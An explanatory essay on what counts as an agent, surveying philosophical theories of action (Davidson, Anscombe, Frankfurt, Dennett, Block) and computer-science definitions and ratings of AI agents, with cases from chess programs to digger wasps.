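# What Counts as an Agent: Task Competence, Free Will, Morality and Drives of One's Own

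## What the question asks and the words it uses

An agent is, roughly, something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers use both words in debates about free will, responsibility and the mind. Psychologists apply them to people who direct their own lives, economists to anyone who makes decisions, and engineers to a growing class of computer programs. These groups disagree about what something needs to count as an agent, sometimes without noticing.

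AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) reports that it reached championship level, made entirely new moves, and got better as its developers removed human input. No human now beats the best chess programs. A three-year-old loses every game, puts the knight wherever it looks nice, and loses interest within minutes. Still, the child is plainly doing things, and some people who would readily say so are reluctant to say the same of the program.

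The child may have several things that the program lacks. The biscuit was the child's own idea, whereas AlphaZero's developers chose the aim of winning at chess. Perhaps the child could also have left the pieces alone. In a few years the child will be able to look back on such an afternoon with regret, and by then the parents will expect an apology. Goals of one's own, free will, self-reflection and moral responsibility have each been defended as requirements for agency, or for some form of it. It is also possible that doing a task superbly is enough for agency, in which case the program lacks nothing it needs.

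### Three questions in one

People can mean different things by "Must an agent have free will?" They may want to know whether something must have free will to be an agent at all, or whether a particular kind of agent needs it, such as one that acts on intentions or one that deserves blame. They may also want to know whether free will is part of what makes an agent a good one. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

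Professional philosophers can talk past each other here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* recounts an exchange over the standard theory of action, which holds, very roughly, that people act intentionally when their own desires, beliefs and intentions cause what they do in the right way. David Velleman objected that people can disown the desires that move them, so the theory leaves the agent out and misses "human action par excellence". Alfred Mele replied that someone who acts on a disowned desire still takes part in the action, though in a defective way, and that a theory of acting intentionally was never meant to explain acting freely or wholeheartedly. Mele seems right about the theory's aim. Velleman can still find the excellent cases more interesting, but a theory of those cases doesn't compete with a theory of action in general.

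It is easy to misread Harry Frankfurt in a similar way. He argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because persons reflect on their motives and care which ones they act on. Someone who cites him to show that an unreflective creature is not an agent mistakes his account of persons, who are one kind of agent, for an account of all agents.

"Good" also has two senses here, skilled and moral. A burglar who can open any safe in two minutes is very good at carrying out a task but is not morally good. This kind of skill is task competence, which means reliable success at tasks across varied conditions and implies no moral praise.

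### The basic terms

Minimal agency is the least demanding notion of agency in the field. Something has it if it regulates its interactions with its environment toward a goal, even if it has no beliefs or intentions. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an account of this sort in 2009. They count even bacteria as minimal agents, though they also require an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism.

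Intentional agency is acting on beliefs, desires and intentions. Most philosophers since the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s have meant this when they said "agency" without further comment. Reflective agency is intentional agency plus the capacity to evaluate and govern one's own motives, as when a smoker wants a cigarette, wishes they didn't, and acts on that wish. A moral agent is one that others can hold to moral standards and that can be morally responsible for meeting or breaching them. To be morally responsible for an action is to be a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Whether a moral agent must also be a reflective one should be settled by argument rather than by definition.

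Free will is the capacity to choose among courses of action with the control needed for the choice to be one's own. Accounts differ on how much control that takes. Much of the debate concerns determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that free will could exist even if determinism were true. Incompatibilists deny this, but they can still believe in free will if they reject determinism.

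Self-actuation means starting and directing one's activity from one's own goals or drives. It differs from self-actualization, a term from humanistic psychology for the drive to realize one's potential. A person who gets out of bed at night to get food from the fridge is self-actuating, whether or not the trip helps them realize their potential. An argument that agents must be self-actuating doesn't support the claim that they must be self-actualizing.

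The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. Chess players do this when they say that the program wants their bishop. These predictions may work very well, but philosophers disagree about whether being predictable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs and desires, or whether the system must also have the right internal states.

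### Which disputes disappear

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a story from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. The man has gone round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so distinguishing the two meanings settles the dispute. For less obvious cases, Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word. The dispute is substantive if the parties can still state something they disagree about, and probably about the word if they cannot.

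Banning the word "agent" can settle a dispute about a robot vacuum cleaner. Chai and Railton describe one that learns a map of the room by wandering around, starts up now and then to check the dust level, and turns itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent in some sense. Suppose a visitor finds this ridiculous because nobody could blame the machine for sucking up an earring. Without the word "agent", both sides agree that the machine uses what it has stored about the room to clean the floor, and that it isn't a fitting target of blame. They disagreed only because the visitor meant moral agents and Chai and Railton meant agents of any kind.

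A dog scratching at a door is a harder case. One observer says that the dog wants to go out and believes the noise will bring somebody. Another agrees with Davidson that only creatures with language have wants and beliefs. They disagree even though neither has used the word "agent". Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff have argued that people may ascribe mental states to animals where doing so best explains the behaviour. The two observers could continue on that basis, though they may have to repeat the test without the word "believes".

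Disputes about what depends on what also remain after the disputed word is replaced. Suppose one philosopher defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and another as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Chalmers would have them write "freedom-1" and "freedom-2" and carry on. They may discover that they agree about everything. But if one holds that moral responsibility requires freedom-2 and the other denies it, they have a real disagreement, which the ambiguity of "freedom" had obscured. The same sentence can therefore start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another. The method may not work for words that express ideas so basic that a speaker who gives them up has no other way to state the issue. Chalmers allows that moral words such as "good" might be like this.

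Some disputes need settling even though they are partly about words. Courts, for example, must decide what counts as "murder" or "marriage". The meaning of "agent" has some of the same importance, because many people take the word to suggest who is to blame. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) were worried enough about this to insist, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, that attributing agency to an algorithm "in no way shifts" moral responsibility from humans onto the system.

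### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A feature is a necessary condition for being an agent if an agent must have it, and a sufficient condition if having it is enough to make something an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates the textbook account with an elephant. If being an elephant guarantees having a trunk, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. It does not follow that everything with a trunk is an elephant.

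One clear counterexample can refute a claim that something is necessary or sufficient for being an agent. The three-year-old at the chessboard plays very badly but still acts, so being good at the task is not necessary. The child is competent at plenty of other things, so the example leaves open whether an agent could be bad at everything. Chai and Railton compare a sponge larva, which swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to settle, with a grain of sand in the current. The grain could happen to trace the same path without steering toward anything, so moving as agents do is not sufficient.

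A counterexample only persuades people who accept the case it describes. Pointing to bacteria won't persuade someone who denies that bacteria act, and it shouldn't without an independent reason to think they do.

A feature that is not sufficient for something can still be good evidence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the sentence "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar." This might be true because Solange says interesting things, or because she can tell which seminars will be good and skips the rest. Her presence is a reliable sign in both cases, but it makes the seminar good only in the first. Task competence could be related to agency in either way. Success at many varied tasks might be part of what makes something an agent, or it might only suggest that an agent is involved, perhaps the one who built the thing.

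### How "agentic" lost weight

"Agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, which *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) translates as "to do or to drive". The adjective "agentic" is newer. According to Merriam-Webster's *agentic*, chemists wrote of things like an "agentic oxide" in the 1800s, and psychologists and sociologists took up the word mainly in the later twentieth century. David Bakan used it to describe self-assertion, the pursuit of mastery and status as opposed to closeness with others. Stanley Milgram, who ran the obedience experiments, used it for nearly the opposite, a state in which people see themselves as "the instrument for carrying out another person's wishes" (quoted in a reader's comment on *The word agent is ambiguous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong).

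Both uses come from ordinary speech, where a free agent answers to nobody and an estate agent works for a client. Economists use the second sense when they describe a principal who delegates a task to an agent, and they worry that the agent may pursue its own aims instead of the principal's.

Albert Bandura, another American psychologist, gave the adjective its most ambitious meaning. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, credits Bandura's 1986 book on social cognitive theory with making the word popular. Bandura (2007) wrote in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* that to be an agent "is to influence intentionally one's functioning and life circumstances". In his theory, agents form plans, look ahead, regulate themselves by personal standards and examine their own functioning. He called human beings an "agentic species" and thought these capacities were distinctively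 human.

Meanwhile, engineers had been using the noun in their own way. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, finds "agent" in a 1973 artificial intelligence paper, and by 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were warning that it might become a "noise term". The adjective came later. O'Toole (2023), in *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a 2010 article on robot performers, whose author contrasted "agentic" with merely automatic, and a 2016 paper on the limits of verifying agentic behaviour in artificial intelligence. O'Toole also quotes a May 2023 newsletter on a program that played Minecraft. Its author defined "agentic" as having goals, reasoning and monitoring one's own behaviour, which is still close to Bandura's meaning.

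The word's meaning soon changed. In the same year Chan and colleagues adopted it in what they called a narrow sense. They made it a matter of degree and tied it to four characteristics: how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how, how directly it affects the world, how far it acts as if someone had designed it for a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. This definition drops self-examination and personal standards, and it replaces intention with acting as if designed for an objective. Chan and colleagues explicitly set aside moral agency and consciousness. In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng went further in *Welcoming Diverse Approaches Keeps Machine Learning Strong*. He recommended the adjective because it comes in degrees, so builders could call their systems agentic and stop arguing over which of them were true agents. He added that the word was a fairly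 good sign of a technical author, since marketers had not yet started using it. By November of that year, one of Merriam-Webster's examples came from a post whose writer asked how much of agentic AI was "just hype".

So engineers use the adjective "agentic" without most of Bandura's theory. They may not have taken the word from him at all, since Merriam-Webster derives the newer sense from "agent", the computing noun for a program that automates certain tasks. Bent proposes calling the engineering property "agenticness", which would leave "agency" to philosophers and sociologists. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, remind software engineers that agency "means something rather different in philosophy and ethics". *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) returns to the older meaning and applies Bandura's properties to the people who direct AI systems. Forethought,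 for example, becomes anticipating how a system will fail before handing it the work. Readers who see a product called agentic learn something about how much it does without supervision, but the label isn't evidence either way about whether the product is an agent in Bandura's sense.

### Eight cases

Proposed requirements for agency are easier to judge against particular cases. These eight cases differ in skill, in the source of their aims, in self-control and in whether anyone would think of blaming them, so a requirement that seems reasonable for one can seem absurd for another.

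- A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point and turns the heater on or off.
- A bacterium keeps itself alive and swims toward food.
- A dog hears the word "walk" and fetches its lead.
- A toddler, like the one at the chessboard, goes after what it wants and is only starting to learn the rules.
- An addict takes a drug while wishing not to want it.
- A psychopath can plan well and knows what the rules are, but feels little guilt or concern for others.
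- A company signs contracts, sets targets and revises them, all through the people who work for it.
- An AI coding system writes, tests and deploys software on a user's instructions, and NIST, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026), describes AI agents that work autonomously for hours.

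## Is it acting, or is something just happening to it?

An account of agency has to begin by separating what an agent does from what happens to it, because a great deal happens to even the clearest agents. A dog that fetches its lead also sneezes and slides on wet tiles, and bacteria that swim also drift. Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, points out that the difference matters in practice. It would be a mistake to dodge a dog as if it were a flying ball, because a dog can change course to catch someone.

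An action can look just like something that merely happens to a person. In an example from the lecture notes *Philosophical Theories of Action*, someone trips and falls down a flight of stairs. Buster sees how much sympathy this attracts and expertly throws himself down the stairs too. A bystander might take both falls for accidents, but only Buster's is an action. Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson from 1963 onwards developed the account of this difference that most later philosophers have either adopted or argued with.

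### Intentional under some description

The best-known example comes from Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without realising it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson holds that these are four descriptions of one action. He meant to turn on the light but not to alert a prowler, since he didn't know one was there. The same action is therefore intentional under one description and unintentional under another, so it is confused to ask whether it was intentional without specifying a description.

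By Davidson's criterion, a person is the agent of an event if there is some description under which the person did it intentionally. A man who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler is the agent of alerting the prowler, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which he did on purpose.

Spilling coffee is a good test of the criterion because "I spilled the coffee" can be true whether or not the spill was an action. Suppose one person tips out a cup of coffee on purpose, and another tips one out believing it is tea. The second person didn't intentionally spill coffee but did intentionally empty the cup, so spilling the coffee is still their action. A third spills coffee because somebody jiggles their hand. This person did nothing intentionally under any description, so they were not the agent of the spill. Mistakes count as actions too. Nobody can misread a sign on purpose,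 but misreading is a way of reading, and the person meant to read the sign.

Alvin Goldman instead held that turning on the light and alerting the burglar are two actions, the first of which generates the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, alerting the burglar is something the person does on either view, so we can identify the agent without settling how many actions there were.

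Anscombe approached intentional action by asking "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells her example of a man moving his arms up and down. He is moving them to operate a pump, operating the pump to pump water, and pumping the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people in the house. Each answer to "Why?" adds a description under which he is acting intentionally. If someone asked why he was pumping water and he replied "I was not aware I was doing that", he would not be pumping water intentionally.

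Anscombe concluded that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. Davidson thought this went too far. A man who is making ten carbon copies as he writes may be doing so intentionally, even if he knows only that he is trying and not whether he is succeeding. Davidson required only that agents know what they are doing under some description, and the man meets that requirement.

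### From wanting to moving

None of this explains what makes an event intentional under a description in the first place. Davidson's answer was that the agent's reasons cause it. In its usual modern form, this causal theory of action has four steps, which the light switch can illustrate:

1. Someone wants the room to be light.
2. They believe that flipping the switch will make it light.
3. The desire and the belief together cause an intention to flip the switch.
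4. The intention causes their finger to move.

Davidson called the desire and the belief together the "primary reason" for an action. He understood desire broadly enough to include both a sense of duty and a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint. The third step, intention, came later. Michael Bratman argued that desires alone don't settle what a person will do. Someone may want clean teeth and know that this means a trip to the dentist, but not go until they intend to. Davidson at first hoped to do without intentions as separate states, but he changed his mind.

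Some of his early opponents thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas nobody can intentionally signal a turn without wanting or intending to signal one. Sunburn is a counterexample, because the sun causes it even though nothing counts as sunburn unless exposure to the sun caused it.

Davidson also had a positive argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut, and he would also like a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. Davidson thought the only way to explain the difference was that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for soda did not.

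Some philosophers explain actions by their goals instead of their causes. They reply that Larry would have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair. This correctly identifies the haircut as his reason, but it is less clear what makes these claims about Larry true, if not that what he wanted influenced what he did. Another group holds that the agent, not any state of the agent's mind, causes the action, a view that matters mostly in debates about free will.

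### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself came up with the case that has caused the most trouble for the causal theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused it to loosen, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Merely adding an intention to the causes doesn't solve the problem, because forming that intention could be what unnerves him.

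Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The right mental states cause the right movement, but in the wrong way. The deviation can also come after the body has moved. In another of Davidson's examples, which he credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man certainly acted, since he fired the gun on purpose, but it is much less plausible that he killed his victim intentionally. Philosophers usually handle such cases by requiring that an intended result come about roughly as the agent planned. This killing doesn't meet that requirement, because the man planned to kill his victim with the bullet.

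The climber is a harder case because the plan is only to let go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists several proposals and reports that none has become standard. One is that the intention must cause the movement directly, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. But signals in the nervous system always come between an intention and a movement, so this proposal needs a way to tell harmless links from harmful ones.

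Sensitivity to detail looks more promising. When people act intentionally, their movements depend on exactly what they intend and what they find along the way. A climber letting go on purpose would open their hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would do something else if they noticed a safety latch. A climber whose grip fails from nerves makes no such adjustments. This explains what went wrong in the nervous climber's case, but it doesn't settle every case. If a neurologist read a patient's intentions from a scanner and stimulated the muscles to match, the patient's movements would follow the intentions in every detail, yet it would still be unclear whether the patient or the neurologist was moving the arm.

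Other philosophers say a movement counts as an action only if the desire or intention keeps guiding it as it happens. In the climber's case, the desire makes the climber nervous but then has no further influence on what the hands do. Kieran Setiya considers continuing guidance the crucial element of the simplest actions.

Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define action entirely in terms of causes, because "in the right way" is then a gap in the definition, though rival theories of action face parallel problems. It matters less for judging a particular case. People see at once that the climber didn't let go intentionally, and they can often tell a loss of nerve from a decision without defining either.

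In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) draws the more radical conclusion that a theory of action should be about control and not about the history of the movement. The climber and the man with the gun have both lost control of what happens, and he thinks this is why nobody wants to call the results intentional. He admits that the inference is not conclusive, because a causal theorist might be able to account for control.

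### Frankfurt's spider

Di Nucci was reviving an idea of Harry Frankfurt's. In *The problem of action* (1988), which first appeared in 1978, Frankfurt argues that a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance as it occurs. He accepts that actions are as likely to have causes as other events are, but denies that a particular kind of causal history is part of what makes them actions.

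Guidance needn't involve any effort. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so never intervenes. The car is still moving under the driver's guidance, because the driver is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively.

Frankfurt distinguishes behaviour that an agent guides from behaviour that is merely purposive. Behaviour is purposive, in his sense, when it would adjust to compensate for interference and the cause of the interference doesn't by itself explain the adjustment. Many bodily processes are purposive in this sense but aren't things the person does. Carter repeats Frankfurt's example of pupils that dilate as the light fades. The dilation serves a purpose, but it is guided by some mechanism in the eye rather than by the person.

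None of this requires a human being. Frankfurt compares a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is moving its legs. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of lecture slides, gives the reasoning: there is a contrast between acting and mere happening in spiders, and it is the same contrast as in people. Spiders don't have intentions, so intentions can't explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore can't explain it in people either. Seven years earlier, Frankfurt had set much more demanding conditions for being a person. The two views are consistent because he doesn't think every agent is a person.

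Frankfurt's argument can be resisted at two points. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, from a related course, questions whether anyone can be sure that spiders lack intentions, and refers students to research on spider cognition. Some jumping spiders look over the possible routes to their prey and then take a detour that puts it out of sight, which at least resembles having a plan. The difference between acting and having something happen to you also may not have to be the same in every case. People and spiders may both act, with acting on an intention being only one way to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours this reading, on which the causal theory describes intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. This seems right. If so, Frankfurt's argument counts against the causal theory as an account of all action, but not as an account of intentional actions such as turning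 on a light.

Guidance also has trouble with the case of a physiotherapist who moves a patient's arm up and down, with a grip loose enough that the patient could stop it at any time. The patient is as ready and able to intervene as the coasting driver, but the physiotherapist is the one moving the arm. Someone who defends guidance has to explain why this isn't the patient's action. The natural explanation is that the patient's intention isn't moving the arm, but that explanation relies on intentions again.

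Several causal theorists have worked out accounts in which an intention starts a movement and then steers it, which causal theories always allowed. The two sides are now closer together, but they still disagree about whether what steers the movement must be a mental state such as an intention. That question is much more pressing for a spider than for a person.

### Whether the beliefs and desires are there

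Anyone who applies the causal theory to a dog or a chess program needs a way to find out whether it has beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, the intentional stance from the first section, it is appropriate to ascribe them when doing so leads to successful predictions, and the same test settles whether the thing is an agent. Realists about mental states also require the thing to have internal states that represent the world in the right way. Most causal theorists are realists, because a desire that can make a climber's grip fail would have to be something in the climber.

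A common objection to Dennett is that he makes agency depend on who is watching. An ordinary chess player can't predict the program's moves without supposing that it wants the bishop, but an observer who could calculate every state of the hardware wouldn't need to suppose this. It would be absurd if the program were an agent for the first observer and not for the second.

Dennett replied that the pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it. In a 1981 essay, he imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict a stockbroker's order from the movements of particles. Their predictions would never be wrong, but if they saw only particles, they would miss that the broker could have placed the same order with different movements of the fingers or vocal cords, and the market would have reacted in the same way. He also denied that his view makes everything an agent. Saying that a lectern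 stays where it is because it wants to doesn't help people predict anything they couldn't already predict.

The reply deals with the charge that agency depends on the observer, because whether a pattern exists and supports predictions is a matter of fact. It is less satisfying to realists. Ned Block described an imaginary machine that converses by looking up each reply in a vast table of sensible conversations that its programmers prepared in advance. Its talk would be as predictable from beliefs and desires as a person's, but Block thought it would have no intelligence at all. The table would be far too big to build, but Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle. Both sides can treat successful prediction as evidence, but if somebody opened the machine and found the table, only the realist would have to change the verdict.

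### Davidson on dogs

Davidson set a different requirement, arguing in 1982 that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. He discussed Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it, and barks up an oak when the cat has gone up a nearby maple. People would naturally say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asked whether the dog also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, if the oak happens to be that tree. He doubted that anything in the dog's behaviour could settle the question.

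Davidson's second argument starts from surprise. Someone who is surprised to find no coin in their pocket realises that they believed something false. Davidson thought that a creature can have beliefs only if it grasps this difference between what it believes and what is so, and that only creatures who communicate through language can grasp it.

By his criterion of agency, if dogs have no beliefs or desires, they do nothing intentionally under any description, so a dog that fetches its lead isn't acting. The same is true of a ten-month-old baby crawling after a ball. Most people would reject one of the premises before they accepted this conclusion.

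In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, while another kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then made some rats ill after they ate the lever's food, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the lever's food pressed the lever less than the others did. If pressing were only a habit, both groups should have pressed equally, because no rat had fallen ill from pressing the lever. The rats seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with how they now felt about the food, which is very close to Davidson's pairing of a belief with a desire.

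Such explanations can attribute too much to an animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kim Sterelny's argument that a drive, which needn't involve any mental representation of a goal, sometimes explains an animal's behaviour as well as a desire would. Each case needs its own evidence, and the evidence is better for rats than for spiders. But Davidson's arguments don't show that looking for such evidence is hopeless. The oak tree example shows that a dog's belief is hard to put into exact English, but it doesn't show that the dog has no belief. And an animal can be wrong, find out and change course without thinking about beliefs as such.

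Part of the disagreement may come from the word "intentional". Ferrero separates a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, it means little more than being directed at a goal, perhaps with a mental representation of the goal, and it applies to many animals. The strong sense involves understanding goals as goals, making plans, and being willing to give and ask for reasons. Someone who says a dog never acts intentionally could be right in the strong sense but wrong in the weak one.

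### What it takes to pass

Recent work puts less weight on the human case. In *Agency*, a short book in the Cambridge Elements series, Pacherie (2026) observes that philosophers have tended to model agency on human intentional action, and argues that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms. Pacherie sets out the classical approach and its limits, then considers what minimal conditions a simpler form of behaviour must meet to count as agency. The book also discusses consciousness and acting together with others.

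The test therefore has two levels. At the lower level, a thing acts if some of its behaviour is directed at a goal and under its own guidance. At the higher level, its beliefs, desires and intentions must also produce and steer what it does. The dog easily passes the lower test and probably passes the higher one, if "intentional" has its weak sense. A thermostat makes up for an open window by running the heater for longer, but it is unclear whether the guidance is the thermostat's own, as it was with the pupils and the eye.

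Neither Davidson's criterion nor Frankfurt's requires agents to have free will or be able to tell right from wrong. An addict who wants a drug, believes it is in the drawer and reaches for it has acted at both levels, whether or not they could have resisted. So has a psychopath who swindles a pensioner. Agency can seem to require more because, as Davidson remarked, people typically attribute it when they are accusing someone or assigning responsibility. But the person who mistook the coffee for tea is the agent of the spill on Davidson's account, and may deserve no blame for it.

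## How far does task competence go?

Guidance and intention both concern how behaviour comes about. Computer scientists have more often defined agents by what they can do, which is easier to check. If only capacities matter, a program that can do enough is an agent, and nobody needs to settle whether it has beliefs.

### Agents defined by their capacities

In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings sorted the definitions then in use into a weak notion of agency and a strong one. A computer system is an agent in the weak sense if it runs without people directly intervening, communicates with other agents, responds to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. It is an agent in the strong sense if its builders also design or describe it using concepts usually applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

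Some definitions were looser still. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven from computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook counted as an agent anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, which seems to include a thermostat. Two years later, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda". Wooldridge's 1999 definition mentioned only the system's "design objectives", so the agenda could be entirely the designer's.

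Recent accounts tend to replace the yes-or-no question with a profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate systems from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, adjusted for how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals the system has to find and balance, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. None of this requires mental states like a human being's. Here are their ratings of four systems, including two older language models:

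| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero that beat the world's best go players, has the lowest rating of the four in every column except autonomy. It can only play go and can affect nothing beyond the board. The scheme gives little credit for being superb at one thing, but a zero can disqualify a system, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something with no goal, or with no way of influencing an environment, isn't an agent.

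Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and intentionality, which here means acting for reasons. One system can be ahead of another on planning but behind on autonomy, so it may make no sense to ask which is more of an agent overall. But Dung treats goal-directedness as more basic than the rest. According to Dung, a robot that picks its movements at random is not an agent, because its movements serve no purpose, even though it might seem autonomous (nobody steers it) and efficacious (it affects its surroundings).

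The standard for having a goal is low. The system must seek out some state in many different situations and try to maintain that state when something disturbs it, so that attributing the goal to the system helps people predict or understand what it does. Every living thing meets this standard, and so does a chess engine. On Dung's account, a pocket calculator does not, even though its answers are always right.

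Chai and Railton list seven capacities. An agent in their sense can, to some degree:

1. represent its environment, its own state and its options;
2. have goals and spend resources on them;
3. form expectations about how valuable each option would be;
4. choose and start a course of action;
5. plan over time and monitor how the plan is going;
6. learn when results differ from what it expected;
7. do all of this more or less independently.

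The sponge larva and the robot vacuum cleaner from the first section both rank low on this list. The larva, for instance, can't plan. Motion-sensitive lights and single nerve cells, which only give fixed responses to stimuli, rank even lower. Chai and Railton group the seven capacities because together they let a system keep pursuing a goal while circumstances change.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary programs: "A process has a program; an agent has a policy generator." An ordinary program carries out steps that somebody has written, whereas an agent works out its own steps towards a goal, which can come from the user. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines "functional agency" as choosing means, without the stronger condition of choosing ends.

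So even the engineers' definitions rarely make skill at a task sufficient. Most of them also require the system to pursue something.

### Success without an agent

Neuropsychologists speak of a double dissociation when either of two abilities can be impaired without the other. Some patients with brain damage understand speech but can barely produce it, while others speak fluently but understand very little. This is good evidence that producing speech and understanding it are distinct abilities. Showing the same for competence and agency would require examples of each without the other.

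AlphaFold looks like a case of competence without agency. It predicts the shapes of proteins so well that two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Chai and Railton remark that people don't usually consider such systems agents, because all they do is predict and classify. If a biologist throws the prediction away, AlphaFold does nothing about it. Someone who thinks competence is enough for agency could answer that AlphaFold has only one skill, and that a system that could succeed at a very wide range of tasks would have to be an agent.

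Ned Block's lookup table, from the previous section, is a problem for this answer. A machine using the table could discuss cricket, grief or the weather, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. In principle, a similar table of movements could control a robot.

If a person could make only a thousand sensible remarks at each of forty turns, the table would need 1,000^40, or 10^120, entries to cover every conversation. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a table big enough for a long conversation wouldn't fit in the universe, so anything that gets through such a conversation must be doing something cleverer than looking up replies.

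Block and Shieber can both be right. Block's table is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence consists in producing sensible replies. Shieber's argument is about evidence, and supports treating wide success as a very good sign of intelligence in any machine people could actually build.

Getting from intelligence to agency takes a further step. The table is an agent on Russell and Norvig's definition, since it takes in input and produces output. It can even handle interruptions, if the programmers anticipated them. But the programmers made every such adjustment in advance, and Block himself said that the only intelligence displayed was theirs, so it is odd to credit the machine with intentions of its own. The example is much less convincing against minimal agency, which doesn't require beliefs or intentions.

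Block's worry about relying on behaviour also appears in two later papers. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) finds many existing accounts circular because they infer agency from outward behaviour alone and so make behaviour the mark of agency, although it can easily mislead people about what is happening inside. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) adds that someone can predict a system well by taking the intentional stance and still not know what causes its behaviour.

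The digger wasp is supposed to be a real example of the same thing. A female *Sphex* wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, comes out, and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and then goes in to inspect again. In the popular version, which Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made famous, she will do this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket, which shows that her seemingly sensible behaviour is a fixed routine.

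Fred Keijzer reviewed the evidence in 2013 and found it much less clear-cut than the story of the endlessly repeating wasp suggests. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published the story in 1879, but he also saw wasps give up the routine after two or three rounds and take the cricket straight in. Later studies had mixed results too, and digger wasps don't normally repeat the routine endlessly. Keijzer criticises cognitive scientists for repeating a good anecdote without checking it.

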